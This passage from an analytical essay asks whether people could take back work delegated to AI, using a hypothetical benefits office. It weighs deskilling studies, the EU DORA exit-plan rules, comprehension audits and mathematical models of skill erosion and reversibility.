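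Small tests can help estimate leverage. A day when most staff are away for training shows which work stops, and a minor demand shows whether managers feel any need to compromise. Neither shows what would happen in a long dispute, because an office can tolerate a backlog for a day but not for a month.

A full strike is better evidence, but it can reduce the leverage it measures. Managers who had never considered extending the AI system to the last 1,000 claims might do so to end the strike, and might then have little reason to reverse the decision when the strikers came back.

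## Testing whether people could take a function back

The longer the benefits office would need to resume its work without the AI system, the more leverage the supplier has over the office. This delay matters even when nobody is bargaining, because people who discover that a system is making mistakes can stop using it only if they have another way to get the work done.

A test of whether people could take a function back compares two durations. **Restoration time** is how long people would need to resume a delegated function at an acceptable standard. **Tolerable interruption** is how long the function can fail before the harm becomes unacceptable. People can still take the function back if the restoration time is shorter than the tolerable interruption.

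Advance notice helps. If a supplier announces that it will leave in a year, people can prepare while the system still works, so the condition becomes:

restoration time ≤ notice + tolerable interruption

An office might therefore pass the test for a planned exit but fail it for a sudden breakdown. Failing means that people would take the function back too late to prevent the harm. It does not mean that the loss is permanent, which is much harder to establish.

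### What people need to resume the work

Skilled staff are only one of five things people need, and any of the five can fail.

| What people need | How it could fail | A check in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to resume the function | The law or the contract does not let the office stop using the system | Find out who could order a return to hand decisions |
| People who can do the work unaided | Practised staff leave or lose their skill | Have caseworkers decide a sample of claims without the system |
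| Working tools and records | Claimants' files open only in the supplier's software | Try to decide last month's claims without that software |
| Understanding of what the AI has been doing | Nobody knows why the system treated past claims as it did | Ask staff to explain a random sample of its decisions |
| Money and time | The office cannot pay recruits, or claimants run out of money first | Compare the cost of hand decisions with the emergency budget |

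Authority achieves little without the other four. A minister could end the office's use of AI in an afternoon, but 12 caseworkers would then have to handle 10,000 claims a month. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that refusing automation preserves people's agency only if they can do something after refusing. An opt-out that leads to delay or worse service is not meaningful. Heydari (2026) points out in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill to perform it.

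The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the office needs a month to get money approved, then two months to recruit, then six to train the recruits, for a total of nine months. Rebuilding the old case software might take five months, but adds nothing to the total if recruits can train on paper files in the meantime. An assessor who looked only at the slowest step would estimate six months, and one who added up every step would estimate fourteen.

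### How many practised caseworkers the office needs

Suppose the AI system fails for good, and the office needs 100 practised caseworkers to decide all its claims by hand. Each practised caseworker can train three newcomers in half a year, and the newcomers can then train others. The number of practised staff can therefore quadruple every six months:

practised staff after n half-years = starting number × 4ⁿ

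For simplicity, this example assumes that recruits are ready to start at once. While they train, the office makes provisional payments to claimants, and it can afford these for nine months.

| Practised staff at the start | Possible after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Restoration time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | – | – | 6 months |
| 25 | 100 | – | – | 6 months |
| 24 | 96 | 384 | – | 12 months |
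| 7 | 28 | 112 | – | 12 months |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 18 months |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Impossible from within |

After two years, the office had 40 practised caseworkers and could have recovered with three months to spare. After four years it has 4, and would have only 16 caseworkers when the provisional payments ran out, enough to decide 1,600 of the 10,000 monthly claims. If it had none, it would have to find trainers elsewhere.

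The limit is 25 practised caseworkers, the smallest number that can grow to 100 in one round of training. The office falls below it long before the last of them leaves. If the number fell steadily from 40 to 4 over the third and fourth years, it dropped below the limit about ten months into the third year. If AI's share of the claims also rose steadily, AI was deciding about two thirds of them by then, and a manager would have seen nothing alarming in that figure.

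A fall from 25 to 24 would make little difference, since 96 caseworkers could probably cover the gap with overtime. The limit also depends on the assumptions. If the office could afford provisional payments for a year, 7 practised caseworkers would be enough. If recruitment took four months, even the first round of training would end too late, and the office would need to keep all 100. Notice can make up for a shortage of staff. With a year's warning from the supplier, the office would have 21 months, and 4 practised caseworkers could restore the service in 18.

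The office could stay above the limit without giving up much automation. Its four remaining practitioners each decide 25 claims a month. If that is enough to keep them in practice, 25 caseworkers could stay in practice on 625 claims a month, and AI could decide the other 94%. The office would then pass the test, which it now fails, even though AI would decide more than its current 90% of claims. But it would have to employ at least 13 more people than it does today and justify their salaries in years when nothing went wrong.

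### Exit plans and comprehension audits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called DORA, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to answer some of these questions about their technology suppliers. Where a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service. It must have a documented exit plan that is "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed. The contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running, so the firm gets some notice.

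Firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts, using templates the European Union prescribes. The register rates separately how hard it would be to replace the supplier and how hard it would be to bring the service back in-house, which the templates call reintegration. Separate ratings are useful because a firm may have five possible suppliers and no staff who could do the work. But a supervisor cannot compare a rating of "difficult" with the number of days customers can wait. A benefits office that borrowed the idea should record how many months it would need to take the work back and when it last rehearsed doing so.

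Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations using AI benchmark their "reversibility capacity". They say an organisation can reverse course only if it maintains human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. The means to deliberate are easy to overlook. To resume work, an appeals panel that had stopped meeting would need members, a timetable and some agreement on how to argue a case, as well as people who knew the law.

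A proposal of October 2026 tests understanding directly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, start from the problem that AI companies' staff can no longer read everything their systems produce. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting would resemble an oral examination:

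- **Short notice.** The meeting takes place too soon for people to learn what they should already have known.
- **No help with answers.** They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.
- **Shared knowledge.** Nobody has to understand everything, but for each important aspect somebody in the group must be able to answer.
- **Consequences.** If the group fails, the company pauses the work, and any release that depends on it, until people have closed the gap. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything.

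The audits would sample the work. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Finding at least one failing project with 99% probability takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest that when the expert on an important system has left, anyone who continues the work should come to understand it within about two months.

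The proposal builds on Lin and colleagues' idea of a "cognitive integrity threshold", the level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. Bodkin and colleagues leave auditors to judge that level case by case against a written standard, rather than calculating it. A benefits office could use the same method by asking caseworkers to explain why the system refused a particular claim. A good explanation would not prove that they could decide 100 claims a month themselves, so the office would need a practical test as well.

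### Whether skills fade while AI helps

The staffing calculation treats each caseworker as either practised or not. Researchers haven't settled how quickly people lose a skill that AI has taken over. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked suspicious spots on the screen. Because it ran only on some days, the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop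 was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Something other than AI may have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the centres also became much busier. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the workload could explain the result. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to distinguish haste from lost skill.

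*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the main measure, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, which does count against a serious loss of skill.

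A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' ability to find polyps without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI. After they stopped, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

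The trial did not directly replicate the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian results still allow for a fall in the odds of finding a polyp, but of at most about 24%, compared with the Polish estimate of 31% for adenomas.

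AI may help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. They studied only six doctors, using existing records.

For the benefits office, the main limitation of all three studies is that the doctors kept performing colonoscopies. A caseworker who only approves recommendations has stopped doing the work, and a few months of assisted colonoscopy cannot show how years of only approving would affect the caseworker's ability to do it.

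Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because autopilots do much of the flying for them. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand and scan their instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Deciding a benefits claim is more like these mental tasks. Because the study tested so few pilots, it is better evidence of which skills are vulnerable than of how fast they fade.

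### What randomised trials add

Randomised trials can give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but many last less than an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In an experiment with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its exclusion rules may have removed more weak participants from the group without AI.

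The people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers did worst, at 65%. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. Fifteen minutes is also too short a time to forget fractions. Participants had probably missed some practice, or made less effort once the help was gone, especially as their pay did not depend on correct answers.

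In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. People with one of three patterns of use, such as asking for explanations, averaged 65% to 86%, while those with one of three other patterns averaged 24% to 39%.

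*The enrichment paradox* describes a longer school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower without it. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, caution that this result is sensitive to how the analysis accounts for the small number of groups. Students whose version of the tutor guided them instead of giving answers did not do detectably worse. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes, such experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and at least one found no later decline.

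These trials are more relevant to the office's recruits than to its veterans. If recruits learned less because they trained with AI help, each practised caseworker might produce only two competent colleagues, rather than three, every six months. The number of practised staff would then triple in that time instead of quadrupling, and the office's limit would rise from 25 to 34.

Researchers disagree about how to measure deskilling. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines it as making worse unaided decisions after repeated help from an algorithm than one would have made without ever having had that help. Measuring this requires a comparison group. An office does not need one to find out whether it could take its claims work back, because on the day of a breakdown it matters little whether AI, age or a change in the rules made its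 staff slow. The office needs to know the cause only if it wants to prevent further loss of skill.

### When organisations had to work by hand

Cyberattacks have forced large organisations to work without their computers at short notice. In May 2021 Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems nationwide after a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. Doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients, but they could not easily get records, scans and test results. The attackers handed over a decryption key within about a week, but the service did not finish restoring its servers until September.

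The aluminium company Norsk Hydro suffered a similar attack in March 2019 and ran some of its plants by hand. The BBC reported that in some cases long-retired workers came back to help their colleagues do this. Hydro was lucky that such people existed and were willing to come.

In both cases, people had done the underlying work themselves, with support from the computers. An office whose AI system both keeps the files and decides the claims could lose its records and its ability to decide claims at the same time.

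### How an office can pass the test without having the capacity

A plan that nobody has rehearsed usually contains steps that no longer work. The office's emergency manual might tell staff to check a claimant's income in a database that closed two years ago. Staff would discover the problem within an hour if they tried to decide ten claims by hand, but they might miss it if they only read the manual.

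Rehearsals can also mislead if staff know about them in advance. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that include AI, mentions a recommendation that teams hold "manual days" to preserve their skills. These are good practice, but they make a poor test if they fall on the first Tuesday of every month, because staff can reread the rules on Monday and leave difficult claims for Wednesday. The office should pick some days and claims at random. It can protect claimants by having a second person check each decision made by hand before it takes effect.

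A rehearsal should also remove only what a real failure would remove. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that people may do worse without AI because they are missing a useful tool, not because their skill has declined. The caseworkers should keep their calculators and rulebook during the rehearsal if these would survive a breakdown, but lose access to the income records if those come through the supplier.

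Counting people by their past expertise can overstate how many could take a function back. Suppose the office counts its 4 practised caseworkers, the 8 people who approve recommendations and 15 retired colleagues who have promised to help. That makes 27, which is above the limit. But if only 5 of the other 23 could still decide claims to the required standard, the office would have 9 and would need a year. Bara warns that experienced people's ability to catch AI errors can decline unnoticed over months of reduced practice, so their own confidence is weak evidence of their skill. A short unaided test would show who can still meet the standard.

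Other offices may also be relying on the same reserve staff. If ten benefits offices use the same AI system and each lists the same 15 retired caseworkers, each office passes when tested alone, but if the system failed, all ten would need those caseworkers at once. An office that plans to borrow staff from its neighbours should check that they could still spare them during a shared failure.

Even an office that passes the test honestly may not protect its claimants. Yao argues that keeping a few experts can leave most of the people affected with no usable way to get an explanation or a remedy. Twenty-five practised caseworkers who don't deal with the public could restore the service after a breakdown, but a claimant who received a wrong decision while the system was running normally would still need a way to reach one of them.

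### When AI does the work better than people

Suppose the AI system gets 2% of claims wrong, while the caseworkers got 8% wrong at their best. Returning all 10,000 claims to people would produce 600 more wrong decisions every month. The office would be reluctant to do that even if it had 100 practised caseworkers available.

Breast screening may already be approaching this position. In the MASAI trial, which Heydari describes, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and helped them detect cancers. An early analysis found that this reduced reading work by 44.3% while detecting cancers at a similar rate. Later results showed that it caught a higher proportion of cancers without raising more false alarms. A clinic that went back to two radiologists for every scan would need about 80% more readings and would probably miss more cancers.

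If the "acceptable standard" in the definition of restoration time rose every time AI improved, people would eventually be unable to meet it even if they had lost no skill, and every organisation would fail the test. For an emergency, a more sensible standard is that decisions made by hand should do less harm than the alternative, which may be no decisions at all or a system that people have good reason to stop. The office could use its caseworkers' error rate from before it delegated anything as that standard.

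An assessor should also include people's performance before delegation in the comparison, to check where AI's advantage comes from. Heydari gives an example in which the performance of people with AI falls from 90 to 85, while that of people without it falls from 80 to 70. AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15 although everyone is doing worse. In the Polish figures, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it after AI arrived, an apparent benefit of about three percentage points. But the same centres had found them in 28.4% of examinations before they had AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance or the change in workload, so it does not prove that AI made care worse.

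As AI improves, organisations find human checks, such as a reserve of staff, harder to justify, while the consequences of going without them grow. Bara calls this the adoption paradox. A finance minister who sees 25 caseworkers making four times as many mistakes as the software will ask why the office still employs them. The best answer is the cost of a breakdown that outlasts the provisional payments, which the office can calculate in advance.

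### Whether switching to another AI system counts

The quickest remedy for a failed AI system may be to switch to another one. DORA allows this, because a bank's exit plan can rely on another supplier instead of its own staff. Whether the switch counts as taking the function back depends on the harm the assessor wants to prevent.

A second supplier protects the office against an outage or a sudden price rise, often better than making decisions by hand would. It also gives the first supplier less power over the office, as long as the two are independent. Two products built on the same model could fail together or make the same mistakes.

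If the danger is that people can no longer correct mistakes, switching to another system helps only if they can tell whether it works. Checking a system takes far fewer people than deciding every claim. Four practised caseworkers could decide 400 claims by hand in a month and compare their decisions with the new system's. If careful review showed that the system had got 8 of the 400 wrong, its true error rate would probably be between 1% and 4%. So the office has a second limit, well below 25 practised staff, under which it would have too few to check a replacement.

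Replacing one AI system with another leaves people just as dependent on AI in general, which matters if the danger is that humanity loses its say over its future. People would still have some influence if they could choose between systems with different goals and enforce that choice, but they could no longer do without AI.

An assessor should therefore report two restoration times, one for moving to another AI system and one for returning to human work. For the office after four years, these might be two months and 18 months. If the last four practised caseworkers left, the first figure might still be two months, because the office could sign a contract with a new supplier and test the new system on old claims whose correct answers it already knew. But once the eligibility rules changed, it would have to take the supplier's word that the decisions were right.

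## Telling gradual, stepwise and one-way loss apart

The benefits office lost its practised caseworkers one at a time, but the time it would need to resume the work jumped from 6 months to 12 and then to 18. Neither pattern shows whether the staff would recover if the office delegated less. Several mathematical models published in 2026 address that question, and they share a feedback loop in which people who rely on AI practise less and lose skill, which makes relying on AI more attractive.

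This feedback can make a population bistable, meaning it has two stable states under the same conditions, and which one it is in depends on its history. For example, two firms might have the same AI system at the same price, but most staff at one work unaided and stay skilled, while most staff at the other depend on the system and could not easily stop using it.

### A model of skill and imitation

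Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who all do the same task, either unaided or with AI. Unaided work is worth the person's own skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1. Work done with AI is worth b, however skilled the user is. Skill then changes in one of two ways:

- without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- with AI: ds/dt = −λs

Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI, both at rate λ. At the paper's main settings, if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, someone who starts with no skill reaches 63% of full skill after five weeks of unaided work and 86% after ten.

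When people reconsider, they look at one colleague chosen at random. If that colleague works the other way, they copy the colleague with this probability:

P = 0.5 + 0.4 × (colleague's payoff − own payoff)

If AI is worth 0.6 and an AI user happens to look at an expert with a skill of 1, the user gives up AI with a probability of 66%. But the user then earns only what their own skill is worth, which may be close to 0. Many people in this position soon go back to AI.

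For the whole population, these rules add up to an equation for x, the fraction of people who use AI:

dx/dt = λ_R β x(1 − x)(b − m)

Here λ_R is how often people reconsider, β is how strongly payoffs affect whom they copy (0.8 in the paper), and m is the average skill of people who work without AI. AI use spreads when b is greater than m and shrinks when b is smaller. The skill of AI users does not appear in the equation, because their colleagues see only the work they produce with AI.

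### Why returning is harder than adopting

In a population of experts, m is 1, so AI spreads only if b exceeds 1. The speed of skill loss doesn't matter yet, because nobody has lost any skill.

Now suppose everyone has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill left, and one person stops. At first this person earns almost nothing. Their skill grows as long as they hold out, but they may go back to AI at any time. Unaided work spreads only if each person who stops persuades, on average, more than one other to stop before giving up, much as a disease spreads only if each patient infects more than one other. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when the person's average skill while holding out is greater than b. At the main settings, the paper's formulas give:

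| Value of AI, b | Average skill while holding out | People persuaded before giving up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.57 | Everyone keeps using AI |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.0 | The threshold |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.3 | Unaided work spreads |

When AI is worth more, people give up sooner, so they regain less skill. When b is between 0.32 and 1, everyone using AI and everyone working unaided are both stable outcomes. An improvement in AI that raises b from 0.9 to 1.1 would end unaided work, and lowering b to 0.9 again would not bring it back. If people never lost skill, both thresholds would be 1 and the change would be fully reversible.

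The speed of relearning sets the lower threshold. Doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes a return easier. Changing how fast skill erodes does not move the threshold, because people who have used AI for a long time start again with no skill, however quickly they lost it.

Skill erosion matters when only some people in a population use AI. When b is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the population tips towards full reliance once about 59% of people use AI. This tipping point falls to 48% if skill erodes twice as fast and rises to 71% if it erodes half as fast. An organisation that wants to be able to return from full reliance should therefore invest in retraining, while tools that keep users mentally engaged mainly delay the need for retraining.

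Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so these figures are not forecasts. They also change considerably with the assumptions. If people choose at random 2% of the time instead of copying a colleague, the range in which both states are stable shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. The random choices keep a few people practising in a population that relies on AI and give experts a few AI users to copy.

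The model fits programmers or analysts who choose their own tools better than it fits the benefits office, where managers decide what to delegate. A similar feedback could still occur there. If managers compare the AI system with caseworkers who have not decided a claim unaided for a year, the system will look better than it would have when those caseworkers were in regular practice, and the managers will delegate more.

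### The same averages with opposite outcomes

Lambiotte's most useful result for an assessor concerns what to measure. Simulated populations that began with the same AI use (70%) and the same average skill (0.6) ended in opposite states, depending on who held the skill. In these simulations b was 0.6, and each person started with either full skill or none. Two workplaces show the difference:

| Per 100 people | First workplace | Second workplace |
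|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 70 | 70 |
| Are fully skilled | 60 | 60 |
| Skilled people among the 30 who work unaided | 30 | 6 |
| Skilled people among the 70 who use AI | 30 | 54 |
| Outcome | Everyone returns to unaided work | Everyone ends up using AI |

In the first workplace, AI users who look at an unaided colleague always see good work. In the second, they usually see bad work, and the 54 skilled AI users are losing their skill without anyone noticing. Lambiotte estimates that an unaided worker's skill influences the outcome about three times as much as the same amount of skill in an AI user. AI users' skill still has some influence because those who stop using AI bring what remains of it to their unaided work.

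Neither the share of work done with AI nor the average skill of the staff can therefore show where the threshold is in this model. Across all the simulations that started with 70% AI use, the best prediction from average skill was right 85.6% of the time. Adding each group's average skill, and how much skill varied among those working unaided, raised this to 96.7%. An assessor could do the same with real staff by testing those who still work unaided separately from those who rely on AI, and reporting both results.

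### How a temporary advantage can leave lasting reliance

Suppose using AI is worth 0.6 and almost everyone works unaided. A supplier then cuts its price enough to make using AI worth 1.2, and later restores the old price. Lambiotte simulated this 20 times for each length of discount, with people choosing at random 2% of the time. Assuming people reconsider weekly, every population returned to mostly unaided work after a 15-week discount. After 16 weeks, 30% of populations stayed reliant on AI, and after 17 weeks all of them did.

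How long the discount must last to have this effect depends on how fast AI users lose skill. If they lose it at a quarter of the usual speed, the discount has to last about 37 weeks. If they lose it at four times the usual speed, 11 weeks is enough. The same would apply to any temporary advantage, such as a staff shortage that makes AI attractive for a few months.

The price was the same before and after the discount, so an assessor who saw only those two prices would find no cause for the change. Someone investigating a real case should therefore ask about past prices, emergencies and pilot schemes as well as current conditions.

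### When the second stable state disappears

Skill erosion does not always produce two stable states. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) study a closely related model in which AI becomes less valuable as more people use it, an effect they call crowding. For instance, an advertisement written with AI stands out less if every competitor used a similar system to write theirs.

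If the work of a fully skilled person is worth 1, their model has two stable states, for some values of AI, only when:

(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

- η is the lowest skill to which AI users can fall.
- ρ is how long people keep to one way of working, compared with how long their skill takes to adapt.
- c is the strength of crowding.
- m is the rate at which people switch at random.

Increasing any of the four parameters makes lock-in less likely. With η = 0, ρ = 1, m = 0.002 and c = 0.25, the left side is 0.25, far above the 0.016 required, so the population can get stuck. Raising c to 0.5 reduces the left side to 0, and AI use then rises and falls smoothly with AI's value. Keeping c at 0.25 but letting AI users retain half their skill (η = 0.5) has the same effect.

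Crowding would matter little in the benefits office, because a correct decision is just as valuable when it resembles other correct decisions. It matters more in advertising, fiction or research, where people pay for originality. Making AI output more varied weakens crowding. In one of the paper's examples, this lowered the value of AI at which people return to unaided work from 0.79 to 0.65, but lowered the value at which they adopt AI only from 0.96 to 0.95. More varied output could therefore make reliance harder to reverse, although Frigerio and colleagues do not conclude that AI output should be less varied.

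The role of ρ involves a trade-off. When people keep to one way of working for a long time, those who work unaided stay highly skilled and remain worth copying, which weakens lock-in. But the population may then split into experts and people who can do little without AI. In three simulated populations, about 40% of people used AI and average skill was about 0.6. In one, nearly everyone's skill was close to that average, while in another most people were near 0 or near 1. An organisation that needed practised people to train the rest would find them in the split population, but perhaps not in the one where nearly everyone was close to average.

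Frigerio and colleagues also offer a test that needs only one survey of AI use and unaided skill. Once a population has settled down, their equations imply:

skill gap between the two groups = variance of skill ÷ [(1 − η) × x(1 − x)]

If 40% of people use AI, η is 0, and the variance is 0.12, then people who work unaided should score 0.5 higher than those who use AI. A very different gap would mean that the population is still changing or that skill does not follow these equations. A gap near 0.5 would support the assumptions about skill but would not show that the population has two stable states.

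### The claim that human capability collapses near 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* puts a number on the threshold. Its model tracks human capability, H, and the fraction of tasks that people delegate, D. People delegate more when AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others delegate. Their capability changes like this:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which requires practice, and the second is forgetting. Unlike in Lambiotte's model, people learn faster the more they already know, so someone who has forgotten nearly everything relearns very slowly at first. The constant ε, set at 0.01, keeps relearning possible.

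In simulations of 100 people, average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80. Average capability fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The fall was steepest at a K of about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold.

In the equations alone, the tipping point is K = 1. The paper attributes the lower figure of 0.85 to random fluctuations that push people into dependence early. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI system at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. When the equations start at 0.95 instead, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. The 0.85 may therefore depend as much on how skilled the people were at the start as on AI.

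The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. The paper estimates that people with no capability would need about 2,000 time units to get halfway back, even if nobody used AI. With the paper's own values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01), they would need only 1,000 if they kept learning at their initial rate, and in the model learning speeds up as capability grows. Solving the equation in full gives about 92 time units. Recovery would be slow, but the equation does not support the paper's statement that a society might need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation.

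Real AI systems have also already passed the threshold. The paper estimates K by dividing a model's scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by human experts' scores. This gives GPT-4 a K of 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 using a lower estimate of its bar exam result. By mid-2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were at 0.94. Yet the later studies of doctors' unaided performance found modest losses or none. This may be because a collapse takes time, or because exam scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. The paper accepts the second point. It does not say how long a simulation step lasts in real life, so it gives no date by which the absence of a collapse would count against it.

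### Whether school scores support the threshold

The paper's main empirical support comes from PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds. With only three parameters, the model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But it used internet access to represent delegation, and the last of these tests took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the fit is not direct evidence about generative AI.

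It also doesn't test for a threshold. The scores declined gently, which models without a threshold also predict. Fitting a separate straight line to each country explained 98.1% of the variation, although this took 30 parameters. The three-parameter version is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it, but that isn't evidence of a sudden drop outside the range of the data.

Newer results don't settle the matter. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, after a record 15-point drop in the previous round. This is consistent with AI eroding skill, but students can use AI for science homework too, and average science scores did not change over the same three years, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

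Results from individual countries are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. *The enrichment paradox* describes Türkiye and Indonesia as countries with little internet access and modest gains. In the decade to 2025, mathematics scores trended up by 35 points in Türkiye and down by 24 in Indonesia, while internet access spread in both.

The OECD finds no single explanation for the overall decline. It suggests many small causes coincided, including less effort on tests that don't affect students' grades, changed reading habits, the pandemic and absence from school. The share of fourth-grade students who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

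The OECD (2026) reports that students who said they did not use AI to draft written assignments did better than those who did. But weaker students may be more likely to ask AI for help. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report* cautions that PISA cannot establish whether technology causes better or worse results.

*The enrichment paradox* fairly calls the threshold a hypothesis, and its policy figures are best read the same way. It reports that making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability when K is 0.9. In the simulation, this is an increase from 0.159 to 0.305, barely above the 0.3 that the paper treats as collapse.

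Some models provide even less evidence of a threshold because they assume one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes a critical level of institutional capacity below which recovery is not worthwhile. Its simulations reach that level in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These estimates depend on the assumed level and cannot show that any real institution has such a threshold.

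### What each shape would look like in the data

To tell the shapes apart, an assessor needs data from periods when people delegated less as well as from periods when they delegated more.

| Shape | While delegation rises | After delegation falls | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous and reversible | Capacity falls a little at a time | Capacity returns along the same path | An average of many offices that each dropped suddenly at a different time |
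| Stepwise and reversible | Little change, then a sudden drop | Capacity returns at about the same point | A new counting rule, or a round of redundancies |
| Hysteresis | Often a sudden drop | Capacity returns only after delegation falls well below the point of the drop | A slow recovery that has not finished |
| One-way | Gradual or sudden loss | Capacity does not return | A recovery slower than the period of observation |

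All four can produce the same record while delegation is still rising. In the benefits office, the number of practised caseworkers fell from 100 to 40 to 4. The office has never tried to reverse this, so the decline is compatible both with a full recovery within months and with no recovery at all. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads have the same limitation. Collecting them more often would show the rise more clearly, but not what would happen if the share fell.

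People may leave work with an AI system because they are satisfied with it, so a long period in which nobody takes work back is not evidence of a one-way loss. An assessor would need a case where people tried to take the work back.

Averages can hide sudden losses. Suppose 100 offices each lose the ability to decide claims by hand within a single month, but at different times spread over eight years. A national chart would show a steady decline of about one office a month, and a reader might conclude that no office had a threshold. A separate record for each office is needed to show that each loss was sudden.

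Delay can also look like hysteresis. In Lambiotte's model with 2% random choices, the true thresholds are 0.82 for adopting AI and 0.48 for returning. But when the value of AI rose and fell over about two years each way, half the population had switched to AI only when its value reached 1.11, and half had switched back only when it fell to 0.19. Treating those figures as the thresholds would give a gap of 0.92, when the true gap is 0.34. To tell delay from hysteresis, the assessor has to hold conditions steady after each change and wait until capacity stops changing.

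The benefits office could do this on a small scale by having each of the eight caseworkers who only approve recommendations decide 25 claims a month unaided. A second person would check every decision, and the office would record the caseworkers' errors each week. If they returned to their old error rate within three months, the loss of skill would be reversible for those eight people at that time. If their errors levelled off at a higher rate, practice alone would not be enough and they might need formal training. Three months without improvement would be worrying but not prove that they could never recover.

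### What documented reversals show

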